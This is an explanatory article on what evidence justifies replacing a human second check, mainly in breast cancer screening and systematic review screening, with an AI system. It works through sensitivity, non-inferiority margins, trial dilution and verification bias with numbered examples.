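# Evidence standards for replacing a human check with an AI system

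## Second checks and the ways an AI system can take one over

A second check is a review of the same case by another person before the decision takes effect. Organisations use second checks where one person's mistake does harm and is hard to notice afterwards, such as when a radiologist overlooks a cancer on an X-ray or a researcher discards a trial that belonged in a summary of the medical evidence. Every case then needs a second trained person, including the great majority that the first person got right. Researchers have been testing for some years whether an AI system can do the second check, and the fullest evidence comes from breast cancer screening and systematic reviewing.

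### Two people on every case

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. Two readers look at each mammogram, and each decides whether the woman should come back for further tests. The programme's image-reading guidance, *Breast screening*, requires this double reading. The readers are radiologists or other specially trained staff, such as consultant radiographers. According to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*, the second reader may or may not know what the first decided, so their judgements are not always fully separate.

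If the two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel looks at the images again and makes the final decision. Some centres send only disagreements to arbitration, while others also send every case that both readers flagged. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) covers 50,000 women from two London centres, one of each kind. With two human readers, the centre that sent only disagreements arbitrated 3.9% of its cases, and the other arbitrated 11.3%.

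A systematic review gathers all the research on one question, starting with a broad database search that returns mostly irrelevant records. Reviewers read the titles and abstracts, discard the records that plainly do not fit, and then read the remaining papers in full. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues, 2025) used three finished reviews in which two reviewers had judged every record and a third had settled disagreements. The largest, on antibiotic-resistant bacteria, began with 21,116 records. Screening by title and abstract left 322, and full-text reading left 25.

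The rules for selecting studies for a review are looser than those for breast screening. Cochrane, an international network that produces reviews of health research, requires two people to make the final decision on whether a study is eligible. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* describes a second person as desirable, but not required, at the title-and-abstract stage. The manual of JBI, another body that publishes review methods, is stricter and asks for two reviewers at both stages (*Selection of studies*). Cochrane recommends duplication to reduce mistakes and make it less likely that one person's biases shape the selection.

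A randomised trial, *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, gives some idea of how much a second reviewer helps. Its 280 participants made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, and the 13 percent is the average for people screening alone. They worked on an online crowd platform, so an experienced review team might miss fewer studies.

### Four roles for an AI system

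An AI system for either task usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a flag. What happens after a flag depends on the role the organisation gives the system.

In its most direct role, an AI system replaces the second reader of a mammogram. One person reads the image, the software provides the other reading, and people arbitrate when the two differ. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies covering about a million screens and found this to be the most common arrangement.

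In triage, the AI system scores each case first, and that score determines how many people review it. In the Swedish MASAI trial, for example, one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read those with the top score.

A system can also give a woman the all-clear without anyone looking at her images if her score is below some threshold. Many papers call this triage, since a score can assign a case to zero readers. It differs importantly from MASAI's kind of triage, which removes the second human reading but keeps the first. In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, between 20% and 70% of screens were cleared with no human reading.

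The mildest role is advice. The software marks suspicious areas or displays its score, and people still make every judgement.

| Role of the AI system | People who read a low-scored case | People who read a high-scored case | When arbitration adds more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary double reading) | 2 | 2 | The readers disagree |
| Replacing the second reader | 1 | 1 | The reader and the AI system disagree |
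| Triage | 1 | 2 | The readers disagree; in some designs, also whenever the score is very high |
| Passing cases with no human review | 0 | 1 or 2; 0 in designs that call women back automatically | The readers disagree, where there are two |
| Advising | 2 | 2 | The readers disagree |

The table applies to a programme that starts from double reading and arbitrates only disagreements. In the United States, where one reader per mammogram is common, the advising row would show 1.

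Britain's EDITH trial, which plans to include 660,000 women, compares two of these roles with ordinary double reading. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes one arm in which the AI system replaces the second reader. In the other AI arm, the system does triage. Cases with low scores get one reader, those with high scores get two, and those with very high scores all go to arbitration. In every arm, at least one person sees every image. If the software cannot process a woman's mammograms, for instance because she has implants, two people read them whichever arm she is in.

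NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* states the aim that most images should need only one specialist. Both arms of the trial fit that aim, but they remove the second specialist for different women. Replacement removes the second human reader for every woman whose images the software can process, unless her case goes to arbitration, while triage does so only for women with low scores.

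Evidence for one role cannot simply serve for another, although people often cite it that way. A 2023 simulation by Dahlblom and colleagues, which Sossavi and colleagues include in their tables, tested the same software in two roles on 14,772 screens from Malmö. Human double reading had found 8.60 cancers per 1,000 women and called back 3.60% of them. When the software cleared the lowest-scoring screens without human review and two people read the rest, the figures were 8.19 and 2.81%. When the software was the second reader, they were 8.12 and 3.80%. Call-backs therefore fell by about a fifth with the software as triage and, if anything, rose a little with it as second reader. The pooled results suggest the same pattern. Call-backs fell by 11% under triage (a group that includes designs with no human review), while the estimate for AI as second reader was a 12% rise, with an uncertainty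 range from a 10% fall to a 39% rise.

Tests of the software on its own provide even less direct evidence. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that the AI has proved as accurate as a human expert at finding cancer in a mammogram, but the software does not judge every case alone in any of the four roles. A screening service needs to know how the pathway performs, meaning the whole sequence of human and AI judgements that leads to a decision. EDITH is designed to measure this.

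### The measures, on 1,000 women

Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and 10 of them have cancer. One reader looks at all the mammograms, with these results (the numbers are invented, but of a realistic size):

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader flags the case | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Reader clears the case | 2 | 950 | 952 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with the condition whom the reader finds, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of women without the condition whom the reader correctly clears, here 950 of 990, or 96.0%. Each is calculated from a single column of the table, so it describes the reader's performance on only one of these two groups.

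Predictive values are calculated along the rows and give a woman who has received her result the probability that it is correct. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged women who have cancer, 8 of 48, or about one in six. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared women who do not have cancer, 950 of 952, or 99.8%. The call-back rate is the share of all women whom the reader flagged, 48 in 1,000, or 4.8%, and can be calculated without knowing who has cancer.

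Overall accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is a poor guide when true cases are this rare. A reader who cleared everybody would be right 990 times in 1,000 and would miss every cancer. Rarity also lowers the positive predictive value, even for a good reader. In the antibiotic review, with 25 eligible studies among 21,116 records, a screener with the same 96% specificity would pass more than 800 irrelevant records.

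Document reviewers say "recall" for sensitivity and "precision" for positive predictive value, but in breast screening the "recall rate" is the share of women called back. Using the terms "sensitivity" and "call-back rate" avoids confusion.

### Combining two judgements

A second reader who is exactly as good as the first would also flag 8 of the 10 cancers and 40 of the 990 healthy women, but not all the same women. If both readers flag 7 of the cancers and 10 of the healthy women, then at least one reader flags 8 + 8 − 7 = 9 cancers and 40 + 40 − 10 = 70 healthy women, subtracting the overlap so that no woman is counted twice.

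| Rule for calling a woman back | Cancers flagged, of 10 | Healthy women flagged, of 990 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Call-back rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader alone | 8 | 40 | 80% | 96.0% | 16.7% | 4.8% |
| Flag if either says so | 9 | 70 | 90% | 92.9% | 11.4% | 7.9% |
| Flag only if both agree | 7 | 10 | 70% | 99.0% | 41.2% | 1.7% |

Flagging a case when either reader flags it can only add to one reader's flags, so sensitivity rises or stays the same and specificity falls or stays the same. Flagging a case only when both readers agree can only remove flags, so it has the opposite effects. How much each rule gains depends on how much the readers' flags overlap. If both readers had found the same 8 cancers, the either-reader rule would not have raised sensitivity, and the second reader would have added only false alarms.

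The choice of rule depends on the consequences of a false alarm. A review team that keeps every record either screener wants will spend some extra hours reading full texts. A screening programme that follows the same rule will call healthy women back for more imaging and cause them worry. Arbitration can reduce these recalls. The two readers in the example disagree about 62 women, 2 with cancer and 60 without. An arbitrator who accepted every disputed flag would reproduce the either-rule, and one who dismissed them all would reproduce the both-rule. A perfect arbitrator would accept only the 2 cancers, for a total of 9 cancers found and 10 false alarms. The tenth cancer would still be missed, because neither reader flagged it and so it never reached arbitration.

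Real arbitrators fall short of that. Among the human readers in the study by Warren and colleagues, arbitration raised specificity from 91.3% under the either-rule to 96.5% but lowered sensitivity from 55.7% to 48.0%. Both sensitivities look low because the true cases include cancers found up to 39 months later.

The same arithmetic applies when one of the two readers is an AI system, so a study tests the combination rule as well as the software. Sossavi and colleagues' tables include a 2023 German simulation by Heywang-Köbrunner and colleagues, who paired the software with one radiologist and applied the either-rule without simulating arbitration. The pair found as many cancers as ordinary double reading, 6.43 per 1,000, but the call-back rate rose from 13.36% to 25.45%. The higher rate is a ceiling, since a consensus meeting would have dismissed some of the flags, and the clinic's rate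 was unusually high to begin with. The increase still shows how much arbitration normally does to limit call-backs.

### Why organisations want the replacement

The main motive is a shortage of people. Yao and Chae (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that double reading doubles the labour on a task where nearly every case is negative. Warren and colleagues cite a 30% shortfall of clinical radiologists in the UK, forecast to reach 40% by 2028, from an earlier workforce census by the Royal College of Radiologists. The College's *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* reports a shortfall of 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and forecasts 40% by 2030. The College has refined its method over the years and warns against comparing the figures directly.

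The census covers all of radiology. LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* quotes the College's president, Stephen Harden, as saying that over 20% of those working in breast radiology will reach retirement by 2030, and that their numbers have grown by an average of only 2% over the past five years.

However, the second read is an obvious place to look for savings. The Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025) reports about 2.1 million breast screens a year, which means about 2.1 million second readings, and suggests AI could free hundreds of radiologists and other specialists. Systematic reviewers also complain about workload, on a smaller scale. Sciurti and colleagues cite an estimate that one review takes 67 weeks and about five people.

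The time savings are less certain than the press releases suggest. Sossavi and colleagues warn that replacing a second reader may just move the work to arbitration. In the College's census, over half of departments already used AI to help interpret some images, and nearly three-quarters of those reported no effect on their workload.

A shortage of readers can explain why a health service wants to drop the second reader, but it doesn't change how many cancers the service would then miss. The remaining sections are about what evidence would justify replacing that reader with an AI system.

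## What a non-inferiority test shows

A screening service that replaces its second reader with software is trying to save the reader's time. The software doesn't have to find more cancers than the person did, but the service needs to know that it won't find many fewer. Researchers test this with a non-inferiority study, a design common in trials of treatments that are cheaper or more convenient than the standard one.

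### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test begins with the assumption that two pathways perform equally well. Researchers reject that assumption only when their results would be very surprising if it were true. If the results are unsurprising, the pathways may perform similarly, or the study may have had too few cases to detect a difference.

In a small invented study of 40 cancers, the human pathway finds 6 that the AI pathway misses, and the AI pathway finds 2 that the human pathway misses. The AI pathway therefore finds 4 fewer cancers, a difference of 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from 23.5 points worse to 3.5 points better for the AI pathway. Because that range includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant, and a careless author could report that the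 two pathways did equally well.

Something similar happened with computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. In a 2008 study of 28,204 women, Gilbert and colleagues compared two readers with one reader using the software. According to the review *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, sensitivity was 87.7% with two readers and 87.2% with one reader and the software. The difference was not significant, but its confidence interval ran from 7.4 points worse with the software to 6.6 points better. The study therefore could not rule out a 7-point loss of sensitivity, which few screening services would accept.

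Researchers very commonly used to treat a non-significant test for a difference as evidence of equivalence, which is a mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a survey by Greene and colleagues of 88 reports, published from 1992 to 1996, that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, the claim of equivalence rested on a non-significant test of this kind.

Large studies have the same problem in their subgroups, which can be too small to support firm conclusions. Warren and colleagues observed "no notable differences" between their AI and human pathways across subgroups. Yet on images from Siemens machines, which included only 35 cancers, the AI pathway's sensitivity was 5.7 points lower, with an interval from 14.3 points lower to no difference. They warn that such small groups limit any conclusion. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the same Google software in five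 NHS services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They estimate that a subgroup needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers before its interval narrows to 5 points either side.

### Reversing the burden of proof

A non-inferiority test assumes that the new pathway is unacceptably worse unless the data show otherwise. Researchers define "unacceptably" before they see any results by setting a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance they will tolerate. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) sets out the logic for medical treatments, and the same logic applies to sensitivity. Let d be the sensitivity of the AI pathway minus that of the human pathway, and let M be the margin.

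- Null hypothesis: d ≤ −M (the AI pathway is worse by at least the margin).
- Alternative hypothesis: d > −M (it is better, equal, or worse by less than the margin).

The researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for d, and the AI pathway passes if the lower limit is above −M. With a 5-point margin, an interval from −3 to +2 passes and one from −6 to +5 fails, although both have the same midpoint. Failing means that the study has not ruled out an unacceptable loss, which doesn't prove that the AI pathway is worse. A pathway that is worse by exactly the margin will still pass by chance in about 2.5% of studies, because that is how often a 95% interval falls entirely above the true value.

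For an outcome that counts harm, such as deaths or wrong answers, the rule is reversed, and the upper limit has to stay below the margin. This is easy to get wrong. *Assessing the validity of abbreviated literature searches for rapid reviews* (Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues, 2016) is a protocol for testing whether quicker literature searches lead reviewers to different conclusions. The margin is different conclusions in 10% of reviews, but as the rule is worded, a quick search passes if the lower limit of the interval is below 10%. If 9 of 60 reviews came to a different conclusion, the rate would be 15%, with an interval of about 6% to 24%, and the search would pass even though its observed error rate was above the margin.

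### A worked example with 723 cancers

Warren and colleagues had 723 women with cancer in their analysis, and the same women went through both pathways. Such data are paired, so the calculation rests on the cancers that one pathway found and the other missed. The counts below are illustrative:

| | Human pathway found it | Human pathway missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pathway found it | 325 | 31 | 356 |
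| AI pathway missed it | 22 | 345 | 367 |
| Total | 347 | 376 | 723 |

The totals of 356 and 347 follow from the study's published percentages. The 31 and 22 reproduce its published interval under the simple formula below, but they are not the study's own counts. Warren and colleagues also allowed for the same pairs of readers arbitrating many cases, so the real number of disagreements may differ.

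Give each cancer a score of +1 if only the AI pathway found it, −1 if only the human pathway did, and 0 if both or neither did. With b cancers of the first kind and c of the second among n, the average score is the difference in sensitivity:

difference = (b − c) / n = (31 − 22) / 723 = 1.2 points

The standard error, which measures how much this average would vary from one sample of women to another, is:

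standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(53 − 81/723) / 723 = 1.0 point

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from −0.7 to 3.2 points. The lower limit is well above −5, so the AI pathway meets the 5-point non-inferiority margin.

The 325 cancers that both pathways found and the 345 that both missed affect the result only by adding to the total, n. For a given n, the disagreements determine the width of the interval. If the pathways had disagreed about 253 cancers instead of 53, with the same total and the same net gain of 9, the interval would have been −3.1 to 5.6 percentage points.

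Kelly and colleagues published real counts of this sort for a simulation in which the software replaced one of two human readers. Before arbitration, the human reader and the software together flagged 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two had flagged. With 2,001 cancers in all, the formula gives a gain of 9.5 percentage points, with an interval from 8.0 to 11.1. Because the whole interval is above zero, the result shows superiority, at least before arbitrators have dismissed some of the flags.

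### What a 5-point margin permits

A margin of five percentage points on 723 cancers is about 36 cancers, so the test allows a pathway to miss nearly 36 more than two human readers and an arbitrator would. That is about a tenth of the 347 cancers the human pathway found. If the same rates held for the roughly 2.1 million breast screens the NHS does each year, the margin would allow more than 1,600 extra missed cancers a year, which would be found later through symptoms or at the next screen.

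A pathway can even be significantly worse and still pass. If the AI pathway alone in the example instead found 16 cancers and the human pathway alone found 37, the AI pathway would be 21 cancers behind, and the interval would run from −4.9 to −0.9 points. The whole interval would be below zero, so the loss would be statistically significant, but it would also be above −5, so the pathway would be non-inferior.

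| Comparison | Interval for the difference in sensitivity, in points | Significant difference? | Non-inferior with a 5-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | −0.7 to 3.2 | No | Yes |
| One reader with the older software | −7.4 to 6.6 | No | Not shown |
| The changed example, 21 cancers behind | −4.9 to −0.9 | Yes, worse | Yes |
| The five-service simulation, before arbitration | 8.0 to 11.1 | Yes, better | Yes |

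A reader learns more from the interval than from the word "non-inferior". In Warren and colleagues' study, the lower limit of −0.7 points corresponds to about 5 of the 723 cancers, which is far more reassuring than the 36 that the margin would have allowed.

### Absolute and relative margins

Both NHS papers speak of a "5% margin" in their abstracts and specify in their methods that it is absolute, meaning 5 percentage points. A relative margin is a share of whatever the human pathway achieves. The two can be far apart:

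| Sensitivity of the human pathway | Lowest sensitivity within a 5-point absolute margin | Share of the human pathway's finds lost | Lowest sensitivity within a 10% relative margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 5.6% | 81% |
| 73% | 68% | 6.8% | 65.7% |
| 48% | 43% | 10.4% | 43.2% |
| 20% | 15% | 25% | 18% |

An absolute margin becomes more lenient as the human pathway's sensitivity falls. Warren and colleagues planned their study assuming that the human pathway would have a sensitivity of 73%, but it turned out to be 48%. The margin of 5 percentage points was therefore equal to about a tenth of the cancers that people find, rather than about a fifteenth.

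Of the 723 cancers, 371 were found only after the original screening round, during the study's long follow-up, and each pathway missed more than 90% of these 371. Including them is a strength because an AI system might find some of them early, but it also increases n without adding many cancers that the new pathway could lose. If n were only the 352 cancers found in the original round, a loss of 36 would be about 10 percentage points.

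A relative margin tolerates losing a fixed share of the cases the human pathway catches, so it allows a larger absolute loss when that pathway is very good. It is safest to state the margin in both relative and absolute terms, and as a number of missed cases, before the study starts.

### Who should set the margin, and on what grounds

Mo and colleagues describe the margin as a compromise, the loss people will accept in exchange for some other benefit. They add that researchers often choose it for practical reasons, such as keeping the sample small. Many never explain their choice. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* (Totton, Julious and colleagues, 2024) found a justification in 62 of 114 trials. Thirty trials based the margin on clinicians' judgement, 20 on patients' judgement and 13 on previous non-inferiority trials. A margin of five points has become somewhat customary.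 *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* uses it for heart attacks, where a missed case has quite different consequences.

*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* summarises the two limits drug regulators place on a margin. The margin should be small enough to preserve part of the standard treatment's benefit over no treatment, typically at least half. It should also be no larger than the smallest loss that matters to patients, given the new treatment's other advantages. The smaller of the two limits applies.

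The first ground requires an estimate of what the second reader adds, because the equivalent of "no treatment" for a second check is a single reader. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, measured this on 99,013 Dutch mammograms. Of the 698 cancers, 82 (11.7%) were found only by the second reader. In another Dutch comparison, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, double reading raised sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reports a gain of 7 percentage points in a Spanish programme, from 87.8% to 94.8%. In Kelly and colleagues' NHS data, first readers flagged 43% of invasive cancers, and 46% were identified in the final decision, after second reading and arbitration.

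These studies differ in their follow-up and their rules for settling disagreements, and Coolen and colleagues point out that radiologists might read differently without a second reader. Even so, the second reader's gains of 3 to 7 points make a 5-point margin look generous. In two of the four comparisons, a service could have removed the second reader without replacing them and stayed within the margin. Preserving half of the second reader's contribution would require a margin of roughly 1.5 to 3.5 points. Kelly and colleagues call 5 points "stringent" compared with earlier breast screening studies. That may be true, but the comparison is of little use if those studies' margins were also wider than the second reader's contribution.

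Patients, clinicians and the health service that pays should set the margin, because they will live with the losses or can judge what the saved time is worth. Developers and trial teams have a reason to prefer a wide margin, since it makes a study smaller and easier to pass. In the NHS study of five services, the Trial Management Group agreed on the 5-point margin beforehand. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues surveyed 334 users of evidence in 33 countries, including guideline developers and health policy staff, about the risk of a wrong answer they would accept in return for a faster review. The median answer, 10%, became the margin. A similar survey about screening could include women who attend and describe the loss as a number of cancers per 100,000 women.

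### How many cancers a study needs

A narrow margin is expensive. Suppose the two pathways are in truth equally sensitive and disagree about a share q of the cancers. For an 80% chance of passing, a paired study needs approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × q / M²

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of passing. In the worked example, q was 53/723, or 7.3%. The last column assumes that about 16 per 1,000 women have cancer over 39 months, as in Warren and colleagues' study.

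| Margin | Cancers needed | Women needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 230 | 14,500 |
| 2 points | 1,440 | 91,000 |
| 1 point | 5,750 | 363,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the required sample size. In simulations by Warren and colleagues, a study needed 200 cancers for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority and 275 for a 90% chance. These figures are close to what the formula gives if the pathways disagree about 6.5% of cancers. The team aimed for at least 200 cancers at each of its two centres.

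A paired study needs far fewer women than a randomised trial. In a trial, each woman goes through only one pathway, so chance differences between the two groups add to the uncertainty. With sensitivity around 48%, a trial with the same 5-point margin would need about 1,570 cancers, or nearly 100,000 women, in each group.

### A weak human comparator

A new pathway can pass a non-inferiority test and still be poor if the pathway it is compared with is poor. Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, tested three AI models on 1,847 Japanese chest X-rays that double reading had flagged for suspected lung cancer, using an expert second reader's findings as the right answers. The first readers had detected 59.3% of the lesions and the models detected between 62.5% and 77.3%, so all three passed with a 5-point margin. But a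 model with a true detection rate just above 54.3% would also have been within that margin. At most, the result supports replacing these first readers, whose X-rays a specialist also read, but not replacing the specialist.

Kelly and colleagues also compared their software with a single first reader. The software's sensitivity was 54.1%, and the first reader's was 43.7%. They chose the first reader as the fairest stand-in for a typical human reader. That choice is reasonable for judging the software, but a service that now has two readers and an arbitrator needs a comparison with all three.

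The first step is to choose the comparator. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* treats a credible, well-established standard as a precondition for the design. For a second check, that standard is the complete human pathway working at its usual level. Researchers should publish the pathway's sensitivity and call-back rate in the trial alongside the programme's normal figures.

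A third arm gives further protection against mistaking an insensitive study for evidence of non-inferiority. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, explain that a trial which finds a new treatment superior has shown that it could detect a difference, while a non-inferiority result does not show this. Poor data or unsuitable cases can make any two pathways look alike. The European Medicines Agency has therefore suggested adding a placebo arm where that is ethical. In a reading study, the equivalent arm is one human reader with no second check. A study of past mammograms already has the first reader's decisions on record. If that single reader is also non-inferior to double reading, the study cannot distinguish a useful second check from no second check.

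### Replacements that each lose a little

A service that has adopted one version of a piece of software may test the next version against it. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe the risk this poses in medicine: a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next trial, and effectiveness declines over a series of trials even though each one succeeds.

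Suppose each of three successive versions truly finds 2 percentage points fewer cancers than whatever it replaces. In a study with 723 cancers and as many disagreements as in the worked example, each version would have about an 85% chance of passing with a 5-point margin. The chance that all three pass is about 61%, and the service would then find 6 points fewer cancers than its two human readers did. That loss exceeds the agreed margin, but no single study would have revealed it.

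Measuring every version from the same starting point avoids this. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends tying margins at least partly to the original placebo-controlled evidence. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids the problem by testing all the treatment lengths in one trial.

A screening service could test each new version of the software on the same set of past mammograms, with known outcomes and the decisions of two human readers. The 5-point margin would then apply to the total loss relative to double reading, however many versions had come in between. Developers must not be able to train or tune their software on the set. People would also have to repeat the arbitration for each version, because different software sends different cases to arbitration.

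### Arms that become alike

In a paired study of past cases, every mammogram goes through both pathways. In a randomised trial, each woman is assigned to one pathway, and some women don't get the one they were assigned. A radiologist in the AI arm might ask a colleague for a second look, or the software might be down for a morning. If the AI pathway truly loses 6 points but one in five women in the AI arm gets two human readers anyway, the measured loss shrinks to 4.8 points, which is inside a 5-point margin.

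This calculation follows the usual method, intention-to-treat analysis, which compares people by the group they were assigned to, whatever treatment they received. People who switch to the other group's treatment dilute the measured difference between the groups. This makes success harder in a trial designed to show a difference, so the method is cautious there, but it usually makes success easier in a non-inferiority trial. Mo and colleagues report that if only 10% of participants switch, the chance of passing a treatment that should fail can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Success becomes harder instead when people who abandon the new treatment end up with something worse than either option.

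The common alternative, per-protocol analysis, includes only the people who received what they were assigned, and they may not be typical. In a rheumatoid arthritis trial that Mo and colleagues discuss, 45 of the 121 patients assigned to a reduced dose stayed on full treatment because their disease was poorly controlled. Excluding them probably left milder cases in the reduced-dose group. A screening trial would have the same bias if radiologists asked for a second look mainly at difficult mammograms, because the per-protocol analysis would exclude those and evaluate the AI pathway on the easier ones.

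Both methods can therefore be wrong in the same direction. Mo and colleagues simulated a trial of a shorter treatment for pneumonia in which 75% of patients followed their assignment and the margin was 10 percentage points. The shorter treatment passed under both methods. They then used inverse probability weighting, which gives extra weight to patients who followed their assignment when similar patients often did not. The estimated death rate was 11.4 percentage points higher with the shorter treatment, and it failed.

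Statisticians still disagree about what to report. In his slides, Mendolia contrasts EMA guidance from 2000, which gives the two analyses equal importance, with a 2024 paper in which Lynggaard and colleagues see no continued role for per-protocol analysis. In separate slides, Lynggaard (2024) points out that the newer practice of defining the target effect in advance doesn't remove the problem if the definition ignores departures from the assigned treatment. EMA is revising its guidance, and the consultation on its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) ran until 31 May 2026.

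Researchers should first decide which effect a screening trial will measure. Intention-to-treat is the right primary analysis if the service wants to know what happens when it introduces the AI pathway, including the extra second looks. The result will hold only while those second looks remain as common as they were in the trial, and a service that adopts AI to save staff will try to reduce them. Researchers should therefore record who read each case and why. If they expect 5% or more of participants to depart from their assignment, Mo and colleagues recommend also planning an adjusted per-protocol analysis.

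A trial's design can also dilute a difference between its arms. Warren and colleagues excluded the 8.7% of cases that their software could not process. If a trial instead gave such women two human readers in every arm and counted them in the result, a 5-point loss among the other women would appear as a loss of about 4.6 points overall, assuming cancers were equally common in both groups. Such a trial should also report the result for only the women whose images the software read.

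### Sensitivity bought with false alarms

Software that flagged every mammogram would pass any test of sensitivity. Yoshida and colleagues' three models did not go that far, but on X-rays from healthy people they produced between 65 and 147 false marks per 1,000 examinations, compared with 2 for the first readers. The non-inferiority test covered only detection, so these false marks did not affect whether the models passed. In practice, a second reader would have to dismiss them.

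Both NHS studies also required specificity to be non-inferior, but they used the same 5-point margin, which is far too wide for specificity. Warren and colleagues' human pathway wrongly called back 3.5% of the women without cancer, about 1,570 of 44,879. Another 5 points would add over 2,200 women, more than doubling the false alarms, and an increase almost that large would still have passed the test. In Kelly and colleagues' study, the software passed easily, with a specificity of 94.3% against 95.2% for the first reader, but it flagged about a fifth more women without cancer. The share of all women flagged rose from 5.5% to 6.5%. Kelly and colleagues caution that specificity can hide differences that are obvious in the false-positive rate.

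Specificity needs its own, narrower margin, and a pathway should have to pass on both measures. Warren and colleagues recommend considering separate margins in future studies. A narrower margin for specificity would require little extra data, because specificity is measured in healthy people and nearly everyone screened is healthy. In their study, the interval for the difference in specificity was only 0.6 points wide, so the same data could have supported a margin of 1 point, which would allow about 450 additional false alarms instead of 2,200.

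## How a study knows which cases were missed

Every sensitivity so far depends on knowing which women had cancer, including those whose cancers every reader missed. A study determines this with a reference standard, its method of deciding the right answer for each case. In the London study by Warren and colleagues, the same decisions by the AI pathway have a sensitivity of 92% under one standard and 49% under another, depending on how long the researchers wait for missed cancers to appear.

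### Errors among cleared cases

A woman called back by the readers has more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, so she soon learns whether she has cancer. If the readers clear a woman who has cancer, nobody knows until it causes symptoms or another test finds it. Verification bias arises when researchers check flagged cases more often than cleared ones. It usually makes sensitivity look too high, because the misses are all among the cleared cases.

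Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 patients who have a scan:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Disease found | Disease expected if everyone had a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases of disease, a sensitivity of 91%. But 5 of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan found disease, so there should be about 50 cases among all 400 patients with normal scans. Scaling up the biopsy results for both normal and abnormal scans lowers the sensitivity to 67 out of 117, or 57%, and raises the specificity from 58% to 91%.

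The correction works only if the scan result alone determined who had a biopsy. A single patient out of 500 can also shift the corrected sensitivity by 10 points. It would be 77% if the 40 biopsies had found 2 cases of disease, and 87% if they had found 1. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in a published study of a cervical cancer test, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Only 122 of its 435 participants had the definitive examination, and one missed case among them would have cut the figure to 70%. The correction is least reliable for good screening programmes, where screening researchers would most like to use it, because those programmes have few known misses.

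Verification bias is common. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Reid, Lachs and Feinstein found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. It also occurs outside medicine. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* criticises two studies of police officers' ability to recognise drug use because the researchers ran toxicology tests only on people who had failed the officers' assessment, so they could not count the drug users who had passed it as errors.

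In breast screening, some missed cancers have been found because somebody checked again. In the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, routine screening of 10,889 women led to 106 cancer diagnoses, and AI support led to another 11. Routine screening therefore found at most 91% of the cancers, although its own diagnoses alone would have shown no misses. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 cancers that screening mammograms had missed. Nine were found because the women were at high risk and also had MRI scans. Similar cancers in women without those scans would have gone undetected for longer.

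### The follow-up window

Doctors can't biopsy every woman with a clear mammogram, so screening studies use biopsy for the women called back and follow the rest to see whether cancer appears. Using two standards introduces differential verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* says that this bias inflates sensitivity and specificity if the flagged cases get the better standard, while *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* says that the direction can vary. In screening, the direction depends largely on the length of follow-up. If researchers stop too early, they count women with undiagnosed cancers as healthy, which makes sensitivity look too high. Waiting for years makes it look too low, because cancers that began after the mammogram are also counted as missed.

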